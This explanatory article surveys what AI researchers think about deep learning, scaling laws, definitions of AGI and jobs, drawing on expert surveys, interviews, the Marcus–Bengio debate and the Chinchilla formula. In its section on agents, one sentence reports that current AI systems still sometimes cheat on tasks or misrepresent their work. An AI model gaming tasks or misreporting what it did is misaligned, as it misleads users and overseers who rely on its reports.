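# What leading AI researchers think about deep learning, general intelligence and jobs

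## What are AI researchers asked, and who answers?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do work people do by thinking. Almost every leading system of 2026 is based on deep learning, and researchers disagree about how far this method can advance AI. Survey teams, interviewers and journalists have asked them whether deep learning will stay dominant, whether today's models can become generally intelligent if companies enlarge or combine them, and what automation will do to jobs. To understand the answers, readers need some idea of how the systems work and how each question defined human-level AI, since the wording differs a good deal between surveys.

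### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers representing, say, a picture or a sentence pass through many layers of multiplication and addition and come out as different numbers. The result depends on the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers it multiplies by. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is useless.

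Training runs in small steps. A computer feeds the network some examples and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs were from the correct ones. It then uses calculus to work out which way to move each weight to make the loss a little smaller. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this a great many times with more examples. The "deep" in deep learning refers only to the number of layers.

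A large language model (LLM) is a network first trained to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. If "Paris" got 0.1, the loss is 2.30; if it got 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Companies pretrain models on much of the public internet, and nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the answers. Scaling means improving a model mainly by adding computation, data and parameters (for practical purposes, weights).

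Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. Companies therefore train it further, partly on worked examples and increasingly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model might attempt a mathematics problem, for example, and a program checks the final answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps of a successful attempt more likely and those of a failed one less likely.

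Pretraining corrects the model at every word, but only towards what somebody has already written. Reinforcement learning may give only one right-or-wrong mark after thousands of words, but it can lead the model to solutions that no person has written down. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, trace much recent progress in mathematics and coding to fast, checkable feedback of this kind. They leave open how widely it will work in fields such as biology, where checking an attempt is slow and expensive. Both stages are deep learning and adjust the weights of the same network in the same sort of way, so a researcher can believe that pretraining on text has little more progress to offer and still expect deep learning to last.

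An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. For example, when a user asks it to fix a bug in a program, the model writes a command, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model is working from. The model then writes the next command. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so any new information is held in the working text.

Chan and colleagues report that, as of late 2026, AI agents complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days and write most of the code inside the companies that build them. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory open since 1859, was proved with AI. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm this caused in the industry. The same kinds of systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some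 research debugging problems that experienced people can solve.

### What counts as human-level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but the term has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight competing definitions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives a stricter one from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The terms high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording.

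| Term | Whose definition | What machines must be able to do | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI's charter, as Sarma and colleagues give it | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | Not excluded | No limit |
| AGI | LEAP, as Lee gives it | Outperform top-10% experts in 90% of non-physical work | Excluded | At most five times a person's |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better than human workers | Included | Below human workers' |
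| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better than human workers | Included | Below human workers' |

A system that drafted contracts, wrote software and audited accounts better than the top tenth of professionals, and did as well across 90% of other desk work, would be AGI by the LEAP definition, even if it cost twice what they do and had no body. Its higher cost would disqualify it as HLMI, and so would its inability to install the electrical wiring in a new house, which is one of the tasks Grace and colleagues asked about. A single occupation that machines cannot take over, such as electrician, also rules out full automation of labour.

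Grace and colleagues told respondents to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Their two terms, one about tasks and the other about occupations, have nearly the same definition, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet respondents dated them decades apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one of their guesses is that some people took the question about occupations to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was drafted largely by language models under human direction, make this mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

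The definition of HLMI varies between questionnaires. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier used the term for machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than doing every task. A date for HLMI therefore means little without knowing which questionnaire it came from.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it enters widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the last. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

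### Surveys, interviews and public argument

For their October 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague about its subject to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the future of AI, and they offered $50 after a paid pilot group responded at a substantially higher rate. To keep the questionnaire short, they put most questions to a random subset of the sample. The HLMI forecast used 1,714 answers, and the forecast for full automation of labour used 774. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), covered two conferences and received 352 responses from 1,634 authors, a rate of 21%.

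No other source gives the breadth of a large survey. With several thousand respondents, a survey can show how widely opinions vary, and repeating the same question can show which way they are moving. Anonymity also lets researchers give answers their employers would dislike, but it prevents readers from tracking how an individual's views change. For example, Jeff Clune and Thore Graepel agreed to be listed as participants in the 2023 survey, and in 2026 they signed Chan and colleagues' paper on AI that automates AI research. The published survey does not link names to answers, so readers can't tell whether they changed their minds.

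Grace and colleagues looked for signs that their respondents differed from the people who did not reply and found none that would change the results much, though such checks are limited when 85% did not reply. Müller and Bostrom's older survey had a badly skewed sample. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found that only 29 of its 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference devoted to building AGI and also had the highest response rate.

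Grace and colleagues acknowledge a problem that even a good sample would not solve. Their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting, and small changes in wording change the dates they give. Respondents also give a year without explaining why they chose it.

Interviews can bring out the reasons behind researchers' views, because an interviewer can ask what a person means by automation or what evidence would change their mind. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities including Princeton and Stanford. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewers prepared questions but could follow up on answers. The university researchers were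 more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this doesn't mean that 80% of the field would. The interviewers chose whom to approach and worked from a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and people with no patience for the subject may well have declined.

Public statements can show who changed their mind, when and why, which anonymous surveys cannot. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described early research results in 2023 that convinced him that machines meaningfully smarter than people could appear within his lifetime, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Warns No One Is Ready for AI's Next Leap* (2026). However, this is one person's recollection, and he works for a company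 that sells the technology.

Interests are even clearer when public figures attack each other. In October 2026 Yann LeCun called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun considers LLMs a dead end, and says he left Meta to build world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His start-up, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to pursue that idea (Tech Times, 2026, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*). Anthropic makes its money from LLMs. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) put its market valuation at nearly $1 trillion in July, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave 19 November as the date of its stock-market flotation.

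Each man would gain if investors believed him. Both may still be sincere, since people also found companies because of what they already think, and no one can tell from the money which came first. Such an exchange shows each speaker's position on a given day, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

### The people who recur

Fourteen researchers appear often in these arguments. A year listed after a job title means the person held that job then and may have moved since.

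| Researcher | Best-known work | Affiliation, late 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Backpropagation, the standard way to compute weight changes | University of Toronto; Vector Institute | Left Google in 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Early neural language models | Mila; Université de Montréal; LawZero | Founded LawZero, a non-profit |
| Yann LeCun | Convolutional networks for images | AMI Labs, executive chairman | Start-up building world models |
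| Richard Sutton | Foundations of reinforcement learning | University of Alberta (2025) | Keen Technologies, an AGI start-up (2025) |
| Ilya Sutskever | AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network | Safe Superintelligence | Co-founder |
| Demis Hassabis | AlphaGo; AlphaFold | Google DeepMind, chief executive (2025) | Google sells AI models |
| Dario Amodei | GPT-3; early research on scaling | Anthropic, chief executive | Co-founder and shareholder |
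| Jakub Pachocki | GPT-4; OpenAI's reasoning models | OpenAI, chief scientist | Employer sells AI models |
| Andrej Karpathy | Stanford's deep-learning course; Tesla Autopilot | Anthropic, pretraining team | Employer sells AI models |
| Fei-Fei Li | ImageNet, a vast set of labelled pictures | Stanford; World Labs (2025) | Co-founded World Labs, which builds world models |
| François Chollet | Keras software; the ARC reasoning puzzles | Ndea; ARC Prize Foundation (2025) | Co-founded Ndea, an AI start-up |
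| Gary Marcus | Critiques of deep learning | New York University, emeritus (2025) | Books and a newsletter |
| Andrew Ng | Google Brain; online courses | DeepLearning.AI | Sells AI courses and events |
| Arvind Narayanan | *AI Snake Oil*, with Sayash Kapoor | Princeton (2025) | Books and a newsletter |

Several of these people have changed jobs, so older profiles of them are now wrong. LeCun spent about twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist before he left in late 2025. Karpathy helped found OpenAI, ran Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022, returned to OpenAI, and left in 2024 to start an education company, Eureka Labs. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 to form a team that uses its Claude models to speed up pretraining research. When he cut his online biography to one line that July, rumours spread that he had already resigned, but he denied them (杨, 2026, *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*).

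Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, has raised $7 billion for Safe Superintelligence, which had not released a product when Globes published *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) in August. A month earlier, the company had secured access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

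Ng's interest is more ordinary. He opens DeepLearning.AI's newsletter with a personal letter, and in the November 2026 issue, *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, an advertisement for tickets to the company's conference for AI developers appears directly below the letter.

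## Do researchers expect deep learning to stay dominant?

None of the researchers who often appear in this debate is known for wanting the field to give up neural networks, not even Gary Marcus, deep learning's most persistent critic. These researchers disagree about what else a general AI will need. The large surveys have not included a direct question about whether deep learning will still lead the field in ten or twenty years. They have included several related questions, and journalists and researchers often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

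People often confuse three claims about deep learning. The weakest is that it will be part of whatever general AI people eventually build. A stronger claim is that LLMs are the right kind of deep learning for general AI, and the strongest is that scaling LLMs will be enough, with no further big ideas. Anyone who accepts the third claim must also accept the second, but plenty of people accept only the first, including LeCun, who has spent his career on neural networks and still builds them.

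| Researcher | Deep learning will be part of general AI | LLMs are the right kind | Scaling LLMs is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Probably, counting reinforcement learning |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | As a component | Perhaps not; may take one or two more breakthroughs |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Yes; thinks they understand language | No (2021) |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | In part | No (2021) |
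| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | No | No |
| Richard Sutton | Yes, if networks can keep learning during use | No | No |
| François Chollet | Yes, to guide a search over programs | Not on their own | No |
| Gary Marcus | Yes, as one part among several | No | No |
| Stuart Russell | Doubtful | No | No |

These short entries oversimplify people's views, and several of these researchers have changed their minds before. Still, the scaling column has far more "no" answers than the deep learning column.

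Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes closest to rejecting deep learning itself. In an interview for Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he said that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which numbers pass from input to output in a fixed number of steps. That limit might matter in the board game Go, for example, where a chain of touching stones survives as long as one of them has an empty point beside it. A child can check this by following the chain from stone to stone, however long it is. On a large enough board, a circuit with a fixed number of layers runs out of steps, so it has to store many particular shapes instead, and will miss some. Russell calls the result "a glorified lookup table" and notes that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

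His argument is weaker against a model that writes out its reasoning. An LLM adds each word it produces to its input, so several thousand passes through its layers may solve a problem that is too long for one. But each pass is still a fixed circuit, and the model still has to learn which steps to write.

### What researchers backed in 2012

A decade earlier, few people would have taken the dominance of neural networks for granted. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 replied. Before asking when HLMI (in their less demanding sense of the term) would arrive, they asked "what are the research approaches that might contribute the most" to it. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options.

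| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
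| Other methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| None, ever | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, neural networks came fourth, behind the study of the human mind, the study of the brain, and cognitive architectures, which join memory, perception and reasoning in one program. That same autumn, AlexNet had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin by combining a neural network with fast graphics chips and a very large set of labelled pictures. The survey listed networks, hardware and data as separate options, and between 35% and 40% of respondents chose each one. The totals don't show how many people chose all three, which would have been the closest thing to a vote for deep learning as it developed. Barely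 a fifth chose logic-based systems, the older alternative.

The ranking is weak evidence of what researchers expect. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before estimating when it would arrive, and they wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". The large group of respondents from a conference on building AGI also affected the result for whole brain emulation, which 46% of them ticked, compared with nobody in the most-cited group. Around 30 people said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. Most of the 30 must therefore have named a year for HLMI after saying that no method would contribute to it.

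### Marcus, Bengio and the case for symbols

Within three years the mood had changed. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton surveyed deep learning for *Nature*. Marcus complains in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that they ended the survey by attacking symbols, which they had hoped to banish from AI altogether. A symbol here is a token, such as x or "mammal", that a rule treats the same way whatever it stands for. A symbolic program given "every cat is a mammal" and "Tom is a cat" concludes that Tom is a mammal, and it would do the same for a cat it had never encountered before.

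Marcus and Bengio debated this question in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Marcus argued for a hybrid approach. He accepted that networks are good at recognising patterns but said they are bad at applying a rule beyond their training examples. In a demonstration he had used since the 1990s, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. People can easily copy the odd number 1111, but the network tends to output 1110.

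The network made this mistake because training changes each weight in proportion to the input it receives. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of that digit never changed, and the network learned only that the last digit of its output should be 0. A symbolic program avoids this mistake because its rule, "output x", doesn't refer to individual digits. Marcus concluded that a general AI needs built-in operations on variables. He also argued that it needs some innate knowledge of objects, space, time and causes, like the knowledge he believes infants have.

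Bengio agreed that the networks of 2019 coped badly with situations unlike their training data and lacked the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2. But he did not want to attach a separate rule system. Rules written by hand tend to be brittle, and searching through all their possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Bare symbols also lose the similarities that networks capture. Inside a network, "cat" and "dog" are long lists of numbers that resemble each other, so what the network learns about one partly carries over to the other. Bengio therefore proposed training networks to reason, using attention (a mechanism for selecting a few items to work on) and modules that they can reuse in new combinations.

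Bengio's approach can solve the copying problem by having the network use the same weights for every digit. Because the network has already seen both 0 and 1 in the other positions, it will then copy the last digit correctly too. But somebody had to decide that the digits should share weights, and Marcus can fairly say that this is the kind of built-in structure he was asking for. Bengio accepted some structure, but he wanted a few very general assumptions and as much learning as possible, whereas Marcus expected to need a good deal more structure.

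In the days after the debate, Bengio and Marcus kept arguing, mostly about what "deep learning" covers. Bengio uses the term for a broad way of building systems that learn layers of representations, whatever kind of network they use. By that definition, a future network that handled variables perfectly would count as a success for deep learning, even if Marcus had predicted that networks would need this ability. A forecast that "deep learning will stay dominant" is therefore much more likely to come true under Bengio's definition than under one that covers only the designs of 2019.

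LeCun and Hinton took much the same position as Bengio in *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Lecture the three published in 2021. (All three were founders of deep learning and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.) They complained that networks needed too many labelled examples or trials and performed worse when conditions changed. They wanted networks to do what symbolic AI had aimed at, such as breaking knowledge into reusable pieces and handling variables, while still working with lists of numbers that training can adjust. They expected scaling to improve existing systems a lot, but said it could not fix these faults by itself, a view that critics of the AI boom later popularised.

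There is also a technical reason for keeping rules out of networks. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. Suppose a rule outputs 1 when a score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If training moves the score from 0.70 to 0.71, the output is still 1. The loss doesn't change, so its derivative is zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights behind the score.

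Engineers can soften the rule by letting a statement's truth value fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as in logic tensor networks. "A and B" can then become, for instance, the product of the two values. If B is 0.8, raising A by 0.01 raises the result by 0.008, so training can again use small changes in the result to adjust the network. But the system loses the clean true-or-false logic that made symbols attractive. LeCun's objection is strong against sharp rules in the middle of a network during training, but weaker against a finished network that calls on a separate program.

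Sutton objects on historical grounds. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that researchers keep building human insights into their programs, and that general methods that use more computation keep outperforming them. "The bitter lesson still applies to today's AI," he told *Nature*, adding that a more "manually crafted" symbolic element was probably a mistake. People who believe in scaling LLMs often quote the essay, although Sutton does not think LLMs are the way to general intelligence. His critics can cite Stockfish, the strongest chess program, as a counter-example because it pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better," says the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who has no patience for the dispute.

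### What researchers assumed their colleagues believed

In May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP). In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* they analysed responses from 327 people who had recently published at least twice in the field's main venues. Respondents said whether they agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the computation and data that could exist this century. They then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

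Only 17% of respondents agreed with the claim about scaling, but on average they had guessed that 47% would. Confidence in scaling may have seemed more common than it was because enthusiasts at the large companies had the most striking results and wrote a good deal about them. Roughly half of the respondents thought that solving the important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, which was more than they had guessed.

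The statement set a lower bar than AGI, since it concerned only useful work with language and allowed until 2100. On that narrower claim, the view of the 17% now looks more plausible than it did. General-purpose LLMs have taken over translation, summarising and question answering, the field's main problems for decades, largely without using explicit grammar. The survey is also a reason to treat interviews with caution, since a researcher who says that "everyone in the field" believes in scaling, or that nobody does, may be badly wrong about their colleagues.

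### The AAAI survey

The most quoted figures come from a scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). For its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) convened 24 experienced researchers under its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. It also sent a long questionnaire to its wider community and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research environment, and about a fifth were students. Respondents were mostly from North America (53%), Asia (20%) and Europe (19%).

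The report states that 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. AAAI also asked respondents to estimate "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half.

That second figure includes the 24.8% of respondents who put the minimum symbolic share at three quarters or more, so the other 37% must have chosen around half. The remaining 38.2% said a quarter or less. About three in four respondents therefore named a minimum that left roughly half or more of the system non-symbolic.

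It is also unclear what the respondents' percentages measure. An LLM might answer a question about compound interest by writing a ten-line program, which an ordinary computer then runs. Nearly all of the computation happens in the neural network, but the answer is exact only because of the program. One respondent might call this system 1% symbolic and another might say half, even if they agree about how it works.

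These percentages represent fewer people than the total of 475 implies, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% is roughly 160 people. Only 31% answered on embodied AI, and three quarters of them agreed that having a body is important for the future of the field. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, tells readers to keep this self-selection in mind. In that chapter, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Live Science attributed that figure to the survey's respondents in general, but only 36% of them answered the question, so it represents about 135 people.

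The society's history probably matters too. AAAI is decades older than the deep-learning boom, and many of its members have built careers on logic, planning and search. A poll at a neural-network conference might well have found less support for symbolic methods. Scientific American notes that Rossi's employer backs neurosymbolic methods as a path to AGI. Yet few respondents insisted on formal logic. Only 37.4% said a process must guarantee correctness to count as reasoning, and only 23.7% said it must use a formal system and solver. The chapter's chairs thought this showed a need to explain the merits of formal methods better.

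### What the 76% were rejecting

Journalists changed the question when they reported it. Live Science replaced "current AI approaches" with LLMs and said most of the researchers believed tech companies had "arrived at a dead end". Scientific American reported that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough. A New York Times passage, reposted as *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?*, left out scaling and said respondents doubted "the methods used to build today's technology". TechSpot stayed closer to the original when it described adding more computing power and data to current models.

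The 76% figure doesn't separate researchers who expect deep learning to remain at the centre of the field from any who think neural networks are a mistake, because both would answer "unlikely". The first group would include LeCun, Bengio and Hinton if they had held to their 2021 lecture, in which they said that scaling alone could not remove the faults of current networks. It would also include someone who expected a new kind of neural network to replace the LLM next year, or a Google engineer who thought LLMs needed one more idea about memory.

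The rest of the questionnaire suggests that few respondents were of the latter sort. Among those who answered on reasoning, 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important, choosing 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Rossi agrees, and Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports that she expects any AGI to combine neural networks with structured reasoning. For example, a language model might propose an answer, and a symbolic component could then check that it makes logical sense. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place.

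The survey is good evidence that researchers in this community doubted in early 2025 that scaling was sufficient, but poor evidence that they expected deep learning to stop being dominant. A method can also dominate a field for decades without producing AGI, as long as nothing else works better.

### Since early 2025

Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, were new when AAAI collected its answers. OpenAI had shown its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In its article on the survey, Live Science reported that benchmark scores had plateaued and that a rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared, and Russell called the gains from scaling since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive".

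Later progress has contradicted that account of a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since moved on to GPT-6. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing faults in real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Models also passed human baselines in competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 alarmed the industry, according to Kahn. Anyone who answered "unlikely" because progress was already slowing had a bad reason.

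The answer may still be right. Proving theorems is a small part of what AGI would have to do, and mathematics is one of the fields with fast, checkable feedback. It is also unclear whether reasoning models count as scaled-up "current approaches", although the new kind of training they use is still deep learning. Respondents who pictured larger models trained on more text can say that companies had to add this new training, as the sceptics expected, but those who already counted o1 as a current approach have a fairly strong reason to reconsider.

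Symbolic methods have gained ground as well, though in a form that makes it harder to say which side of the old argument was right. Models now routinely write and run code, and much AI mathematics uses proof checkers, which are programs that test every step against fixed rules of logic. Marcus can cite both as cases where symbols are essential. But this is far from the symbolic AI of Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, which now holds more than 25 million axioms. Kaelbling, in the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, called that approach "almost surely a bad idea". When an LLM writes its own program, no person has crafted the rules in it, so Sutton's historical objection hardly applies. Jiayuan Mao, who studied with Kaelbling, would go further and have systems invent their own symbolic representations.

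Nobody seems to have asked researchers the AAAI question again, so any estimate of how many of the 76% have changed their minds is a guess. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) is the closest companion to the survey, but it drew on roundtables with AI researchers in February and March 2025, before most of this progress. It also presents its authors' own ideas and doesn't count opinions. A repeat survey would be more informative if it asked separately about larger LLMs, LLMs with more reinforcement learning, and neural networks of some other design. With AAAI's wording, Amodei's closest colleagues and his fiercest critics could give the same answer even if they disagreed about all three.

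## Will larger models and more training be enough?

The case for scaling starts from the finding that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation grow together. Researchers can fit the curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of much larger ones. A team that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, published such curves in January 2020. People who think scaling will be enough expect new abilities to keep appearing as the loss falls, but the curves alone can't show that this will happen.

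### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted a formula to the losses, which most people call the Chinchilla formula after the model they went on to build:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss per token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, a as 0.34 and b as 0.28.

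The language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes a hundred times the computation.

| | Chinchilla | Tenfold N and D | Tenfold again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
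| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Relative computation | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the gap between the loss and the floor, E. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06.

The formula also helps companies decide how to use a fixed amount of computation. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. It took about as much computation to train as Chinchilla, but the formula gives it a slightly worse loss of 1.99. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher with a quarter as many parameters, and other companies then began training on far more text.

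The published constants were a little off. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recovered the data from one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula. They put the floor at about 1.82, so the 1.81 in the table is slightly lower than the corrected formula allows for a model of any size. With their constants, the first tenfold step lowers the predicted loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. Their results still support the advice to increase parameters and data at about the same rate.

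### From loss to abilities

Raising e to the power of the loss gives a number called perplexity. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about seven, meaning the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between seven equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.81, the perplexity is about six. The drop from seven to six would not help anyone guess whether the larger model can find a bug in a program.

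One difficulty is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy or don't matter much. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens contains one that depends on a long calculation. If a model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by only about 0.004. The model might have learned to do the calculation, but predicting punctuation slightly better could have lowered the loss by the same amount.

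Small improvements can also produce sudden gains on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. Someone who measured only finished tasks would see an ability appear from almost nothing, even though the underlying skill had improved steadily.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains the best public data on this question. It gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 after pretraining alone. The table combines figures from *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) with the typical probability that each loss implies for the correct next token.

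| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transform work in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solve one long-open mathematics problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

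These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI measured them on different text, which was mostly easier to predict. Only seven percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that solved problems researchers had thought about for years. Pachocki expects further large advances in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

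A scaling law is therefore good evidence that the next model will predict text better, and history gives some reason to expect that the model will have new abilities. But a scaling law can't show that these will include the abilities that AGI would need and current models lack.

### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Many people who expect scaling to work also rely on the history in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Chess programmers spent years encoding what strong players know, and then Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods replaced programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

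Sutton thought the pattern arose because adding human knowledge helps at once and is satisfying, but the gains level off while computation keeps getting cheaper. Search and learning benefit most from cheaper computation. He concluded that researchers should build in only general methods that let a system discover things for itself.

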